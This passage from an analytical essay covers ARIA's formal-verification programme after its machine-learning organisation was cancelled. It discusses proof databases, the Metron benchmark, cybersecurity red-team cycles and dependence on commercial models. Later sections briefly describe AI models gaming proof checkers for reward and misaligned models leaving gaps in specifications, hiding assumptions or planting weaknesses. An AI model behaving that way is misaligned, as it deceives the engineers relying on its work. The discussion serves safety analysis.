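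| (b) Coherent reasoning | Application teams, if they need it | General methods for learned inference |
| (c) Safety verification | General-purpose agents, using shared infrastructure | Testing the agents on large random systems |
| (d) Policy training | Application teams, if they need it | The planned comparison with uncertified controllers |

ARIA always intended the human-AI interaction teams to build the workspace in which engineers and AI assistants write a world model together. The machine-learning organisation was supposed to supply assistants fine-tuned for this work, and general-purpose models now have to take their place.

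The same teams are responsible for expert elicitation, which means drawing out knowledge that people may never have written down. Suppose one engineer knows that the battery's bad hours come in clusters, and another knows that a pump stops if the battery runs empty at noon. A good workspace would collect both facts, show each engineer what the other had assumed, and give them sample days to accept or reject. Ammann also wants the workspace to direct people's attention to the most important decisions, because a small team may supervise very many agents.

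ARIA planned to judge these teams by reviews from users elsewhere in the programme. Reviews can show whether an interface is useful, but they may miss errors in a model. An engineer might, for example, approve a battery model that has no capacity limit. The cancelled organisation would have had to propose a quantitative measure for its world models and track its progress against it, but nobody clearly has that duty now.

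The infrastructure teams are building the system in which general-purpose agents will search for proofs. Programmers usually store proofs in text files meant for human readers. Ammann instead wants a database that stores every model, specification and proof as a structured object. Each agent would keep its own copy, so that many agents could try different arguments in parallel and merge their results later. The database would check each proof before storing the theorem.

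Suppose an agent has proved that the battery meets its 0.1% limit with a rise probability of 0.80, while an engineer working on another copy has corrected the probability to 0.79. Ordinary version-control software could merge the two changes without reporting a conflict if they were in different files. The planned database should reject the merge and report that the limit is no longer met, since the risk at 0.79 is 0.13%. It should also avoid rechecking parts of the grid that the change doesn't affect. The same database would store neural certificates, along with the counterexamples that ruled out earlier attempts, for agents to use in the next round.

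The theory teams still handle the difficult mathematics of random systems. In August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active, including Mirco Giacobbe's work on supermartingale certificates and Alessandro Abate's on certifying AI agents. One of the seven closed projects concerned a technique for verifying neural networks, though "closed" may only mean that the contract had ended. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the active projects, published a paper in 2026 on combining the Lyapunov functions of separate components. If something similar works for probability bounds, it could help with networks of interacting batteries.

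Learned inference has no team of its own. The theory teams are designing languages that can express uncertainty with or without probabilities, but someone still has to compute answers from models written in those languages. The programme also needs this computation less than it did. For example, the specification for an SSH server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely, needs no probabilities because the server should never admit anyone who hasn't proved their identity.

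Inference would matter again if ARIA funded work on epidemics or the climate, which Ammann lists as possible applications. She suggests that verification in these areas might aim for consistency instead of correctness, and consistency is close to the coherence that objective (b) required. But she hadn't decided whether to open another applications call in 2027, the programme's last year.

Policy training is in a similar position. Ammann still describes a certified system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, but as something an application team might build later. ARIA let its existing projects on physical systems run to their planned end. In one of them, SAILS, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Nobody is now responsible for developing general methods of training certifiable controllers,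 or for the planned demonstration that such a controller can outperform uncertified ones. Yun and colleagues' simulated drone is the closest thing to that demonstration so far, though it did not come from ARIA's plan.

### Duties to the software teams

Under ARIA's June 2025 call, the cancelled organisation had two duties to the software teams. It was to sign off their requirements in May 2026 and maintain their code from August or September 2027.

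The first duty has most likely passed to ARIA's own staff. ARIA had already planned to review the software teams after 12 months, around June 2026, and to stop funding any that had no workable way forward. The main test for the infrastructure teams was whether they had defined the requirements thoroughly. ARIA's staff can judge that, but the machine-learning organisation would have been more likely to notice a missing requirement, because it was going to connect its own training runs to the software.

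The cybersecurity teams are the obvious replacement users, but they don't have to use the programme's tools. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann invited them to use whatever AI and tools they could get. This is sensible, since they started work in 2026 and the programme's software isn't due until 2027. However, the software could be finished before anyone has relied on it for real work.

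Finding a new owner for maintenance is harder. If work started in June 2025 as planned, the infrastructure teams' 27 months end around the beginning of September 2027, and the interface teams' 30 months end around the beginning of December, the month the whole programme ends. Ammann lists stewardship of the open-source tools, including their maintenance, standards and governance, among her open questions.

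If someone finds a bug in a proof checker, somebody has to fix it quickly and recheck every stored proof that might have depended on it, so a proof checker can't go without maintenance for a few months as much other software could. ARIA could pay the original teams to continue, or look for a foundation or company to take over. Either option would need money after 2027. The original plan dealt with this by giving the job to an organisation that had to find long-term funding from other sources.

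### From secret methods to open tools

The tooling strand was open from the start, so ARIA reversed its approach only for the AI that uses the tools. ARIA had wanted a guarded organisation to develop that AI in secret. It now hopes frontier companies will develop it instead, by training their models on tools and examples that ARIA gives to everyone.

Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, is trying to influence that training with *Metron*, a benchmark it is developing with two partners and funding from ARIA. Galois is making the tools and scoring methods public so that AI companies can connect them directly to reinforcement learning, but keeping the test problems private so that models can't do well by remembering published answers. Galois expects companies to optimise for what a good benchmark measures. Metron's tasks come from real software, so it gives companies a reason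 to make their models better at verifying code but not at modelling a battery.

Dalrymple expected such training to work well because a trusted checker is harder to game than a set of test cases. That is probably right, but a model rewarded for accepted proofs gets the same reward for exploiting a flaw in the checker, and large-scale training gives it many chances to find one. ARIA warned in its May 2026 cybersecurity call that AI-driven search would "relentlessly" find such flaws, and included proof checkers among the software it wanted teams to verify.

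None of this addresses the earlier concern about misuse. A trusted checker stops an AI system from cheating on a specification, but it would also accept a valid proof for a harmful specification. Someone could still use an AI system trained on the open tools to search for a controller that drains the battery.

ARIA has a better answer for software, where a proof that a server safely rejects malformed input helps whoever runs the server and is hard to use as a weapon. A failed proof could help an attacker, since a counterexample in someone else's program may reveal a way to break in. But frontier models already find such flaws without proof tools. ARIA's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Defenders probably gain more from the tools, because a completed proof rules out a whole class of flaws.

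ARIA has mostly set the concern aside for physical systems. Secrecy may now prevent less misuse, but a harmful controller could still do as much damage. In the second thesis, Ammann asks how institutions can keep the technology accountable and reduce its harms, but leaves the question open. The risk is probably small while nobody in the programme is developing general methods for training controllers. The risk would grow if ARIA returned to power grids with much better tools, and nobody could then withdraw the code ARIA had already published.

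### The cybersecurity projects as a test

ARIA's cybersecurity call offered £20 million for teams to build important security software and prove that it has the properties its users rely on. Applicants had to make AI central to their plans. The call also tests the programme's new assumption that off-the-shelf models with good tools are enough.

ARIA had some grounds for optimism. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines of code, had taken people about 27 person-years, or about one for every 340 lines. On the large 2025 benchmark, models had solved 82% of the problems in Dafny and 44% in Verus, compared with 27% in Lean.

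Ammann's letter adds a more realistic case. The organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This is impressive for such widely used software, but the property is unusually easy to specify and doesn't guarantee that the program makes files smaller.

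The funded teams work in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, a team builds and verifies a component.
2. For one week, an independent red team, which has been able to watch the work throughout, tries to break it.
3. In the last week, the team studies the red team's report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

The red team can look for mistakes in the specification and for anything the proof leaves out. One of ARIA's suggested targets is an SSH server. In 2024 security researchers found a flaw in a widely used one. The flaw, called regreSSHion, could give an attacker full control of a machine. It depended on the server being interrupted at a particular moment, so a proof that assumed no interruptions would not have ruled it out.

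ARIA expected to fund three to six teams and one red team. By October 2026 it had announced eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It has kept the call open. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the next cut-off and 30 November as the decision date, and ARIA planned further rounds after that.

ARIA has announced no red-team results. If the first teams started on 1 September as planned, their first red-team week was in mid-October. Three cycles would end around mid-February 2027, when ARIA planned to hold an interim workshop.

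Good results would be useful evidence about proof search, especially as ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs. The results would be much weaker evidence about world modelling or control, because general models were already strong at software. If the red team found nothing in a week, some doubt would remain, since attackers can't try everything.

The teams' expertise makes the results harder to interpret. ARIA looked for people who already knew formal methods and security well, so a success might depend as much on their skill as on the models. ARIA could separate the two by recording how many hours people spent on each proof and by giving the same target to a newer model a few months later. Because the teams are free to choose their AI methods, ARIA could also record whether any of them had to fine-tune a model. If several did, the assumption that off-the-shelf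 models are enough would look doubtful.

### Relying on commercial models

The cybersecurity teams can rent access to models from companies, whereas the cancelled organisation would have fine-tuned its own copies of a frontier model. Those companies may raise their prices, withdraw a model or refuse a request. ARIA expects each team to budget an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. Seven cycles at that rate would cost £1.4 million, which is 40% of a £3.5 million award or 56% of a £2.5 million one.

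The red team has to attack software with the help of AI, so its biggest problem is likely to be models that refuse cyber requests, as the public GPT-6 Astra does. The other teams mostly need code and proofs, so they should have less trouble. Open-weight models would avoid the problem, though they may be less capable. They might also suit a grid operator that doesn't want to send a detailed model of its network to an outside company.

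A finished proof doesn't depend on the model that wrote it, so if a company withdraws a model halfway through a project, the team keeps its proofs and can continue with another model. Changing models is riskier for drafts of specifications, because a new version might leave out a condition that the old one usually included. The software wouldn't report an error, so a person would have to notice the omission.

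The same difference matters for alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its users intend. A misaligned model couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could leave a gap in a specification, fail to mention an assumption to the engineers, or put a weakness in code that the proof doesn't cover. Dalrymple had planned to keep drafting and proof search separate, but teams may now use the same frontier model for both. Its drafts may also be harder for people to review.

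Ammann acknowledges that the benefit of AI to the programme depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. One of the open questions she lists is whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

Some of the cybersecurity work would be useful even if they didn't. Another of ARIA's suggested targets is a system that gives an AI agent access only to the files, tools and network connections it has permission to use. The design assumes that an attacker may already control the agent. A proof that the agent can't exceed its permissions would hold whether or not the model was aligned, although the agent could still misuse the access it had.
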